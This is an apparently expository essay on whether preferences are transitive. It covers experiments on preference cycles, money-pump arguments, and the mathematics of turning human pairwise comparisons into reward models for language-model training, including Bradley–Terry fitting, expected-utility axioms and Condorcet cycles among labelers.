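Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticised the new analysis for assuming that a person draws a fresh ranking for every choice. If people instead keep the same preferences for a while, choice frequencies can hide cycles completely. Suppose someone has the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a in half of the sessions and the opposite cycle in the other half. Every choice probability is then 1/2, which satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, even though the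 person's preferences are cyclic in every session.

*A Comparison of Two Stochastic Mixture Models of Choice* describes Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, which assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions and that errors in the answers are independent. The model uses the frequencies of whole combinations of answers, so it can detect a recurring cycle. Birnbaum wrote in 2013 that a group including Regenwetter had conceded that their method would misdiagnose some of these hypothetical examples, but had argued that the true-and-error model has similar problems.

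The two sides hardly differ on how common cycles are with Tversky's gambles. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested hundreds of people and found very few who repeated an intransitive pattern.

Other gambles produce more cycles. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first; $1, $6 or $8 in the second; and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. All three pay $5 on average. If we draw independently from two lotteries at a time, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, found lotteries for which cycles can be the most common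 pattern, though Birnbaum later argued that changing preferences combined with errors could explain the results.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, try to use response times to distinguish cycles caused by error from cycles of genuine preferences. People take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, and make more errors in those choices. If a cycle is due to error, at least one of its choices should therefore be slow, whereas all the choices in a cycle of genuine preferences can be fast.

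The authors applied this idea to two earlier experiments on lotteries, calling a choice fast if it took less than the participant's median time. In the first experiment, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 20.6% of the potential cycles on average, and in just over half of those violations every choice was fast. In the second, the figures were 15.4% and 90%.

Majority choices alone can be misleading if errors favour one option, so the main analysis is stricter. It uses choices and response times together to identify the preferences that the data reveal whatever form the errors take. The model gives each pair of options a strength of preference, v(x, y), which need not be the difference between two utilities. The authors report a substantial number of cycles that no transitive preference with errors can explain, even if the preference changes from one occasion to the next.

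Many of these cycles run in the opposite direction from Tversky's. People repeatedly accept slightly smaller prizes for slightly better chances, then accept much worse chances for a much larger prize, returning to the first option. Ignoring small differences in the prize can explain this pattern, but ignoring small differences in probability cannot. The percentages are shares of potential cycles, not of people, so most people could still be transitive in most of their choices.

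Cycles are rare in some other areas. In *Transitive mate preferences* (2021), Wang, He and He returned to May's subject by having participants choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Participants rarely showed cycles, and transitive models described most of them best. Strong stochastic transitivity, the most restrictive of these models, performed best. Wasson and colleagues report that a recent study by Regenwetter and others also found people's moral judgements to be transitive.

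Together, the experiments suggest that most people have few stable cycles, but that carefully spaced options with two competing attributes can produce them in some people. If so, a utility function is a good approximation for most individuals, but it cannot be assumed to fit everyone.

### Is it irrational to have a cycle?

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Davidson and colleagues credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their version, Mr. S. is about to become an assistant professor.

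1. The department head offers to make him an associate professor for $25. He prefers that job, so he pays.
2. The department head offers him the full professorship for another $25. He prefers that too, and pays again.
3. The department head points out that he would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and offers to arrange it for a further payment.

If the third swap also costs $25, Mr. S. is back in his original job and $75 poorer, and the department head can offer the same swaps again.

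The argument assumes that Mr. S. will pay a little for anything he prefers, that his preferences stay the same, and that he considers each offer by itself. The preferences of the adviser who likes the nearest meeting place do change. They might pay to change the venue three times a week and end up where they began, but each payment would get them a shorter walk.

A common reply concerns the third assumption. Suppose Mr. S. knows which offers are coming and that the department head will stop after the first refusal. He can see that if he accepts the second offer and becomes a full professor, he will go on to pay for the assistant professorship and end up there $75 poorer. He prefers to refuse the second offer and remain an associate professor, $25 poorer. So he accepts only the first offer, and has paid $25 for a job he likes better than his original one.

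But foresight does not protect him from a more persistent department head. Suppose the head makes three offers regardless of his answers, each for the job he prefers to his current one, and $25 is never enough to change his mind. He will accept the last offer.

At the second offer, accepting will move him two steps around the cycle, and refusing will move him one. He prefers the job two steps away, so he accepts. At the first offer, accepting will bring him back to the assistant professorship after all three trades, while refusing will leave him a full professor after the other two. He prefers to be an assistant professor, so he accepts. He therefore pays $75 to stay where he is, even though he foresaw everything. He would have done better to refuse all three offers, but that would have meant sticking to a plan against his own preferences.

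Davidson and colleagues also give an argument that involves no trading. They call a choice rational if the person prefers no other available option to it. Mr. S. cannot make a rational choice because, whichever of the three jobs he picks, he prefers one of the others. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that if he compares two jobs at a time and eliminates the one he likes less, the order of the comparisons determines which job he ends up with. If he starts with the full and assistant professorships, he keeps the assistant professorship, then rejects it for the associate professorship. Starting with a different pair would give him a different job.

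A milder version of the money pump applies to intransitive indifference. In the coffee example, a person who is indifferent between neighbouring cups might agree to swap cup 0 for cup 1, cup 1 for cup 2, and so on, until they hold a cup they like less than cup 0. Davidson and colleagues consider this inconsistent. But a person who is indifferent between two cups doesn't have to swap them, so they can avoid the loss by refusing.

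Some philosophers and psychologists defend certain cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that the money pump does not apply when an option's value depends on what the person rejected to get it, as it can in competitive situations. Having x after rejecting y may then differ from having x after rejecting z, so a series of trades need not return the person to the same position. Baumann (2022) also treats choice as essentially comparative in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, and argues that some intransitive preferences are rational because the value of a difference need not be proportional to its size.

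Tversky accepted that a cycle exposes a person to the money pump but doubted that the students were irrational. Comparing complicated options one attribute at a time saves effort and usually approximates what a person wants well. The method fails when someone arranges the options to exploit it, as Tversky did when he chose the gambles.

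## From an ordering to a reward

Developers of language models also collect pairwise choices, because it is often easier to pick the better of two outputs than to define what makes an output good. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can prefer one. Developers fit a utility function to many such choices and then train a model to score highly on it, using the function's numerical values and not just their order.

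### How reward learning works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps.

1. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Developers use the choices to fit a reward model. This is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), which should be higher for the responses people chose.
3. Developers train a policy, which gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training changes these probabilities to raise the expected reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

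*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) writes the expected reward as the sum of π(y|x) r(x, y) over all prompts and responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y. This treats the reward as a utility function for single outputs and then averages it, which requires the sizes of the differences between rewards to be meaningful, as well as their order.

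### Outputs are countable, but policies are not

A text is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet. We can list all texts by length, and alphabetically within each length, so the set of texts is countable. The set of prompt-response pairs is countable too. A person's strict preferences over single outputs therefore have a utility function if and only if they are asymmetric and negatively transitive, without any further assumption about order density or continuity.

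The set of policies is uncountable. For example, a model might answer "yes" to a question with probability p and "no" otherwise, and each real number p from 0 to 1 gives a different policy.

A ranking of policies can therefore lack a utility function even when the ranking of outputs has one. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes a tie-breaking rule that produces such a ranking. Suppose a developer ranks policies by how often they answer correctly and uses politeness only to break exact ties. The possible outputs are a correct answer, a polite wrong answer and a rude wrong answer, and the numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent the developer's ranking of them.

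At any accuracy below 100%, a policy that is always polite when wrong ranks above an equally accurate one that is always rude when wrong. As with milk and rice, each level of accuracy would need its own interval of utilities, so no utility function represents the ranking of policies.

### What the order leaves out

A ranking of outputs does not determine the utility function for a ranking of policies, even when one exists. Suppose three outputs have scores of 0, 1 and 2, from worst to best. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 give the same order. But a policy that produces the best output 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.8 under the first set of scores and 4 under the second, so it ranks below a policy that always produces the middle output in the first case and above it in the second.

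| Scores | Expected reward, always the middle output | Expected reward, 40% best and 60% worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 4 |

This disagreement is harmless if there is only one prompt and the policy can be anything, because both sets of scores favour always producing the best output. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue on these grounds that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order. Reward models are commonly used to pick the highest-reward response from several generated ones, and any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves that choice unchanged.

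They therefore propose a simpler reward model, an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won or lost its comparison. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, they found this approach effective. Their argument is right for choosing among finished outputs, but not for every way of training a policy.

One exception is training with a penalty. The usual penalty is a positive number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy π₀. For a single prompt, training then maximises

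Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The solution is the policy π\*(y) = π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where π₀(y) is the starting probability of y and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this formula gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, we get β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

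If the three outputs start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained policies are as follows.

| Scores | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 10 | less than 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% |

Changing β cannot make the two policies agree. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the ratio of best to middle equals the ratio of middle to worst for every β. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, the ratio of best to middle is always the ninth power of the ratio of middle to worst.

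The other exception occurs when improving the answer to one prompt worsens the answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it was higher at the end of training than at the start.

They also prove that comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot settle such trade-offs. Suppose one model gives a better answer to a medical question and another gives a better answer to a question about spelling. A developer who cares more about medicine should choose the first model, and one who cares more about spelling should choose the second. But both developers rank the answers to each question the same way, so they supply identical data. Any algorithm will therefore select the same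 model for both, however many of these comparisons they collect, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

People could instead compare answers to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues tried in their experiments. But learning that a good medical answer is better than a good spelling answer does not show whether the improvement on the medical question is larger than the improvement on the spelling question. The choice of policy depends on the sizes of these improvements. The policy has to answer every prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of all the answers to one prompt does not change which policy is better.

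### Strength of preference from choice frequencies

One source of information about the size of differences is how often people choose one option over another. In the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each option has a score r, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

With scores of 0, 1 and 2, people choose the middle output over the worst 73% of the time, and the best over the middle equally often. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, they still choose the middle over the worst 73% of the time, but they choose the best over the middle 99.99% of the time. Both sets of scores put the outputs in the same order, so only the frequencies distinguish them.

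The model assumes only that every choice probability is strictly between 0 and 1 and that odds multiply. For example, if the odds are 3 to 1 for x over y and 3 to 1 for y over z, they must be 9 to 1 for x over z. Any option z can serve as a reference, with r(x) defined as the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over z. Because odds multiply, the log odds of x over y are r(x) − r(y), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Changing z only adds the same constant to every score, so the probabilities determine all the differences between scores.

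In 1959 Luce gave a similar rule for menus of any size. Each option has a positive weight, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight on the menu. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on the other options on the menu. When there are only two options, with weights e^{r(x)} and e^{r(y)}, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This was straightforward in the model's original use, ranking competitors who meet many times. On one public leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe, 130 language models averaged more than 26,000 matches each. But when developers train a reward model, people typically compare each response with only one other, once, so nobody observes how often they would choose it.

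The reward model therefore has to pool information from similar texts. If people chose the more detailed answer in 73% of comparisons between broadly similar pairs, the network can fit a score difference of 1 to all of them. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites this implicit learning as a reason standard training picks up some information about preference strength from labels that record only the winner. Pooling also assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same scores. If they don't, a frequency of 73% may mean that 73% of people firmly prefer one answer, without anyone preferring it moderately.

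The logistic curve is itself an assumption, and Debreu showed how to do without it in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). He looked for a utility function u with

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d).

This requires only that larger differences in utility go with higher choice probabilities, whatever the shape of the curve. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) states the main condition, called the quadruple condition: if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). It is necessary because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). For example, if someone chooses a over b 80% of the time and c over d 70% of the time, they must choose a over c at least as often as b over d, so choosing a over c 55% of the time and b over d 60% of the time would violate the condition.

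*Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) gives the other condition, solvability. If P(a, b) ≥ q ≥ P(a, c) for some probability q strictly between 0 and 1, there must be an option e with P(a, e) = q. Together, the two conditions guarantee that u exists and determine it up to a zero and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. For instance, if P(a, b) = P(b, c), then b must be halfway between a and c in utility, and we can keep dividing the scale in this way.

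Solvability requires a richer set of options than texts provide. Suppose someone chooses text a over text b 70% of the time. Since P(a, a) counts as 50%, for every real number q between 50% and 70% there would have to be a text e with P(a, e) = q. There are uncountably many such numbers but only countably many texts. Countability made it easier to represent the order of texts, but it rules out using Debreu's theorem to measure the differences between them.

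Davidson and Marschak point out that with finitely many options, we can still list the inequalities that the frequencies imply and check whether any utilities satisfy them. But a wide range of utilities may do so. Suppose people choose the best output over the middle one more often than they choose the middle one over the worst. If the worst has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the middle one can have any utility strictly between 0 and 1/2. The 40% gamble has an expected utility of 0.4, so we cannot tell whether it beats the middle output without an assumption about the curve, such as that it is logistic.

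Another problem arises when people always make the same choice. Davidson and Marschak observe that someone will always choose six cents over five cents, and a large sum of money over nothing. If equal probabilities meant equal differences in utility, one cent would matter as much as the large sum. They therefore assumed that no choice probability is 0 or 1. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection to reward models. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements about the same value because it relies on choice frequencies, which show how reliably people can tell which option is better but not always how much they care.

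Sun and colleagues' bound on the error in a reward difference grows as the choice probability approaches 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

### Strength of preference from lotteries

The other classical approach is to ask about gambles. If a person is indifferent between the middle output for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of the best output and a 50% chance of the worst, scores of 0, 1 and 2 fit. If a 10% chance of the best is enough to make them indifferent, scores of 0, 1 and 10 fit. Debreu treats both approaches in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), where he calls the one with gambles "stochastic objects of choice" and the other "stochastic act of choice".

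John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what preferences over lotteries must satisfy. In the version given by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, there are four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which together amount to a weak order. The other two apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

- Independence: for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
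- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some p the person is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

Here pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. Independence means, for example, that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.

The axioms hold if and only if some utility function ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The proof is short when there is a best and a worst output. By continuity, every output is tied with some gamble between the best and the worst, and we define the output's utility as the probability of the best in that gamble. This probability is unique because independence implies that a higher chance of the best is always better. Independence also implies that the person is indifferent when we replace each output in a lottery with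 its tied gamble. The lottery then becomes a single gamble between the best and the worst, and its probability of the best is the original lottery's expected utility. So the lottery with the higher expected utility is better.

The only arbitrary choices are the utilities of the best and worst outputs, so differences in utility are meaningful, and we can express comparisons of them as preferences. Bowling and colleagues note that A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D exactly when the person is indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C.

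This also shows the limits of Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. Questions about lotteries are also "A or B?" questions, and their answers determine a cardinal utility. The theorem only rules out learning the trade-offs from comparisons of single responses to one prompt. Comparisons between whole policies would supply the missing information, but they are much harder to make.

Lambert says that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in principle gives designers "license" to use a single number as the reward, but that its assumptions are doubtful for human feedback. People's preferences drift, for instance, and their choices depend on how the options are displayed on screen. The theorem also derives its scale from choices between lotteries, whereas labelers choose between two definite texts, so the reward model's scale comes from choice frequencies. The policy then maximises the average of those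 scores as if the scale came from lotteries.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't guarantee that the two scales agree. A person's choice frequencies might fit scores of 0, 1 and 2 even though they would give up the middle output for a 10% chance of the best. Davidson and Marschak give a condition that would connect the scales: the person should choose a over a coin toss between a and b exactly as often as they choose the coin toss over b, which puts the coin toss halfway between a and b on the frequency scale. Comparisons between single texts cannot test this condition because none of them includes a coin toss.

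### Rewards that add up over time

An agent that acts in several steps usually receives a reward at each step and maximises the total. In his reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposes that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of such a reward. Bowling and colleagues set out exactly which conditions preferences must meet for this to hold.

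Suppose an agent alternates between observing and acting. Its finite histories of observations and actions are countable, as finite texts are, and preferences apply to lotteries over these histories. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. We could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility, but that change may depend on the whole earlier history. A fifth axiom is needed to get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

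The axiom says that each step t has a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1. If t happens first, the strength of the preference between any two continuations A and B is γ(t) times what it would otherwise be. Writing tA for "t, then A", this means that

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

Like other comparisons of differences, this is equivalent to indifference between two lotteries, so the only numbers the axiom needs are the discount and the probabilities. Rearranging the equation shows that u(tA) − γ(t)u(A) is the same for every continuation A. If we call this quantity r(t), then u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), so the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this repeatedly turns the utility into a discounted sum of rewards.

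Some sensible goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a developer wants a writing assistant to use either British or American spelling consistently. The better spelling for the second paragraph then depends on which one the first paragraph used. The axiom rules this out because the discount cannot be negative, so the first paragraph can weaken the preference between continuations but never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar example and mention that adding the relevant history to the agent's description of its situation can solve the problem.

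A strict limit on how often a policy behaves in some way violates independence instead. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that is rude in at most 10% of its replies. Policy A has a helpfulness of 5 and is never rude. Policy B has a helpfulness of 8 but is rude 20% of the time, so the developer prefers A. Policy C has a helpfulness of 0 and is never rude. An even mixture of B and C is rude 10% of the time and has a helpfulness of 4, while an even mixture of A and C is never rude and has a helpfulness of 2.5. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the developer prefers the one with B. No expected reward can represent these preferences, because an even mixture's expected reward is the average of its two policies' expected rewards, so if A has a higher expected reward than B, the mixture with A must also have a higher expected reward than the mixture with B.

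### Optimal policies without a reward

A goal may have an optimal policy even if no reward expresses it. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if, at every point the agent might reach, no other policy offers a better prospect from there on. They prove that, in problems with finitely many observations, actions and steps, an optimal policy exists if preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy half of the independence axiom. This half requires that if A ≿ B and each is mixed with the same C in the same proportion, the mixture with A is never worse than the mixture with B.

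The proof works backwards from the last step, where the agent chooses an action with the best prospect. At each earlier step, it does the same, given what it will do later. The agent may not know which observation will come next, but the half-axiom ensures that if one plan is at least as good as another after every possible observation, it is also at least as good beforehand.

The developer who uses politeness only to break ties satisfies these conditions, so an optimal policy exists even though no utility function ranks all the policies. In any one finite problem, a reward that adds a small enough bonus for politeness to the accuracy score can still lead to the same policy. How small the bonus must be depends on the problem, so no fixed bonus works for every problem.

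Completeness and transitivity alone are not enough to get from an ordering to a reward. In an example similar to one by Colaço Carr and colleagues, an agent can press a button after a coin toss. Before the toss, the best plan is never to press it, but once the coin has landed heads, pressing it is better. No policy is therefore best both before and after the toss. The preferences at each moment are consistent, but mixing outcomes reverses them.

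### Collecting the strength of preferences directly

Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labelers, who reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. For example, the value was 6.34 for replacing an error message with a full answer to a question about data structures, and 0.13 for replacing one accurate explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal one.

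The method assumes that a five-dollar improvement is worth five one-dollar improvements. The labelers' dollar amounts were hypothetical. Because some labelers name larger sums than others, the method divides each labeler's values by their standard deviation.

In the most direct test, labelers also said which of two models they preferred overall, a manageable question because the models differed on only three prompts. Whitfill and Slocum compared DPO with a version that fits the stated payments. Their version favoured a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for their version and 33% for DPO.

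In a larger experiment with preferences simulated from an existing reward model, the new method achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. The simulation put DPO at a greater disadvantage than real data would, because the simulated labeler always chose the response with the higher reward, however small the difference. Its choice frequencies therefore gave no information about how strongly it preferred one response to another.

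With real labels and full training, the gains were smaller. On new prompts, the new method produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the prompts by willingness to pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. One would expect this pattern if the payments shifted training towards larger improvements.

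Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, because the model's logistic curve describes how often people choose each response in a given pair, not how many pairs in a dataset have large or small differences.

A less demanding option is to let labelers call a response "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits a reward model to such grades by learning thresholds that divide the possible reward differences into bands, one for each grade. On new comparisons, the model's predictions were within one grade of the labeler's answer about 85% of the time. Unlike the threshold in a semiorder, which separates a preference from a tie, these thresholds also separate weak preferences from strong ones. But grades are coarse, so if a labeler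 calls both the spelling correction and the medical correction "much better", those grades provide no basis for valuing one correction above the other.

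## Cycles in the preference data used to train language models

Using choice frequencies, payments or grades to measure the strength of a preference assumes that a single set of scores underlies the data. But developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. When that happens, no reward model can match the majority preference on every pair.

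### A cycle from consistent people

Suppose three equal groups of labelers compare three answers to the same question. The first group ranks them a > b > c, the second b > c > a, and the third c > a > b.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Third group | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | b | a | two thirds for a |
| b or c | b | b | c | two thirds for b |
| c or a | a | c | c | two thirds for c |

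The majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The dissertation adviser's three daily rankings had the same pattern. A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input, so its score cannot depend on which group a labeler belongs to.

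In a cycle of this kind, the smallest of the three majorities is at most two thirds. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps around the cycle, so the three majorities add up to at most 200%. A cycle is impossible if more than half of the labelers share the same complete ranking, because the majority then follows that ranking on every pair.

Some kinds of disagreement never lead to a cycle. Suppose the answers differ only in length, and each labeler prefers the answer closer to their own ideal length. If the number of labelers is odd, the majority always agrees with the labeler whose ideal is the median. When that labeler prefers the shorter of two answers, so does everyone with a lower ideal, and together they are more than half. The majority's ranking is therefore the same as the median labeler's, which is consistent. Cycles become possible when the answers differ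 in several ways and labelers weigh the differences differently.

### When a reward model can match the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*), show that some reward model captures the majority's preferences over a finite set of responses if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. By their definition, a reward model r captures the majority's preferences if r(x) > r(y) whenever more than half of the labelers prefer x to y. They assume that each labeler ranks the responses without ties and that no pair of responses splits the labelers evenly.

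If the majority's preferences contain a cycle, no reward model can represent them, because the reward of each response in the cycle would have to exceed itself. Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. If the majority prefers x to y and y to z, it must also prefer x to z, because there are no ties and preferring z to x would create a cycle. The majority's preferences are therefore transitive, and without ties that makes them a weak order. Each response's reward can then be the number of other responses that the majority prefers it to.

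The theorem implies that if the majority preferences form a cycle, no reward function can represent all of them, whether or not it was fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. Using a larger network or a different choice curve therefore cannot solve the problem.

We can find out whether there is a cycle by checking three responses at a time. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members and starts with x ≻ y ≻ z. If the majority prefers z to x, these three form a shorter cycle. If it prefers x to z, we can leave out y and get a shorter cycle. Either way, the original cycle was not the shortest.

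Cycles of three responses can be counted quickly from the number of wins each response has. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that Kendall and Smith introduced for judges who compare every pair. In any three responses that do not form a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. A response with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so adding up these numbers for all responses gives the number of triples without a cycle. For example, four responses form four triples. If they have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the sum is 3 + 1 = 4, so there are no cycles. If they have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so the other two triples are cycles.

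### Evenly split labelers

The no-tie assumption holds when an odd number of labelers rank all the responses, but it can fail when the number is even. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and another ranks them c, a, b. Both prefer a to b, but they disagree about whether either is better than c. There is no cycle, but negative transitivity fails, as it did when someone preferred $955 to $950 but could not rank either against $1,080.

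A reward model with r(a) > r(b) still captures these preferences as Liu and colleagues define it. Their definition requires a higher reward for the option a majority prefers, but it also allows one option to have a higher reward than another without a majority preferring it. With ties, the absence of cycles therefore guarantees only this one-way representation. Because r(a) > r(b), the model cannot give c the same reward as both a and b, so it has to rank c above or below at least one of them, even though the labelers are evenly split on that comparison.

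Liu and colleagues suggest that a more precise comparison can always resolve a tie. In this example, a third labeler would break both ties. But if that labeler ranks the responses b, c, a, the three rankings are those of the Condorcet paradox, and breaking the ties creates a cycle.

Checking three responses at a time is also no longer enough to find every cycle. Suppose four labelers rank four responses, from best to worst, as abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. They prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a, each by three votes to one. They are evenly split over a and c, and over b and d, so no three of the responses form a cycle.

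### How likely is a cycle?

There are six ways to rank three responses, so we can describe a population by the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues simulated many such populations and found that about 6% had cyclic majorities. The 6% is a proportion of possible populations, not a rate measured in real ones.

They then consider a panel of labelers who each pick a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three labelers and three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only if the labelers hold the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox, one each, or the three reverse rankings. Each set can be assigned to the labelers in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

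The probability grows quickly with the number of responses. Suppose there are 300, and we divide them into 100 separate groups of three. A random ranking orders each group independently of the others, so the probability that none of the groups contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. In general, Liu and colleagues prove that with n responses and at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle is at least

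1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches one exponentially.

They prove a similar result for a model in which some responses are better than others. A labeler picks the top response, then the second from those that remain, and so on. Each pick follows Luce's rule, which makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive numbers however many responses there are, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers. We can again divide the responses into groups of three, each with some minimum chance of containing a cycle.

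### Random panels and real populations

These results are about the votes of a panel, and the population it comes from may have no cycle. Under the Luce model, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a labeler ranks x above y are the weight of x divided by the weight of y. In a large population, the majority therefore prefers the response with the greater weight, and the logarithms of the weights are a reward function that represents every majority preference. If all rankings are equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair, so it has no majority preferences and therefore no cycle.

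The cycles in both models therefore come from the chance selection of labelers, so a developer would not want a reward model to reproduce them even if it could. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, and this probability falls towards zero as the panel grows. A larger panel fails to help only when the weights are equal, because chance still decides every vote.

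By contrast, the cycle among the three groups in the Condorcet paradox persists no matter how many labelers we recruit, because it reflects a stable disagreement in the population. The exponential results do not show how common such cycles are.

Real labelers may also agree far more than random ones. Nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, and such lopsided comparisons are unlikely to be part of a cycle. Cycles are more likely among responses of similar quality. Language models can write many such responses, so the large sets in the theorems are relevant to training even though no one collects votes on every pair. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cyclic majorities occur in real data, but one example is not enough to estimate how often they occur.

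### What is known about human labelers

An experimenter can measure cycles in one person's preferences only if that person compares all three pairs from a set of three responses, and cycles in majority preferences only if several people compare each pair. Training data often contain neither set of comparisons, because each response usually appears in only one comparison.

Even a very large dataset may not show whether people's preferences contain cycles. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled *LFQA-HP-1M*, a dataset of 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. One of its three sources infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. If one comment has a higher score than another despite being posted later, the dataset records that readers preferred it. If the scores come from the same moment, these labels cannot form a cycle, because each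 one favors the comment with the higher score. The absence of cycles would then not be evidence that the readers' preferences had none.

Jahan and colleagues report how often AI judges choose in cycles, but not how often the human labels form cycles. The laboratory experiments on individuals suggest that stable cycles are uncommon, but most of those experiments used gambles, and people might judge long texts differently.

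Chawla and colleagues provide indirect evidence of cycles in preferences pooled across people. They analysed choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. They fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores, to comparisons between 50 kinds of pedestrian. The largest component, with a weight of 59%, favours sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favours sparing doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and a third has the remaining 15%.

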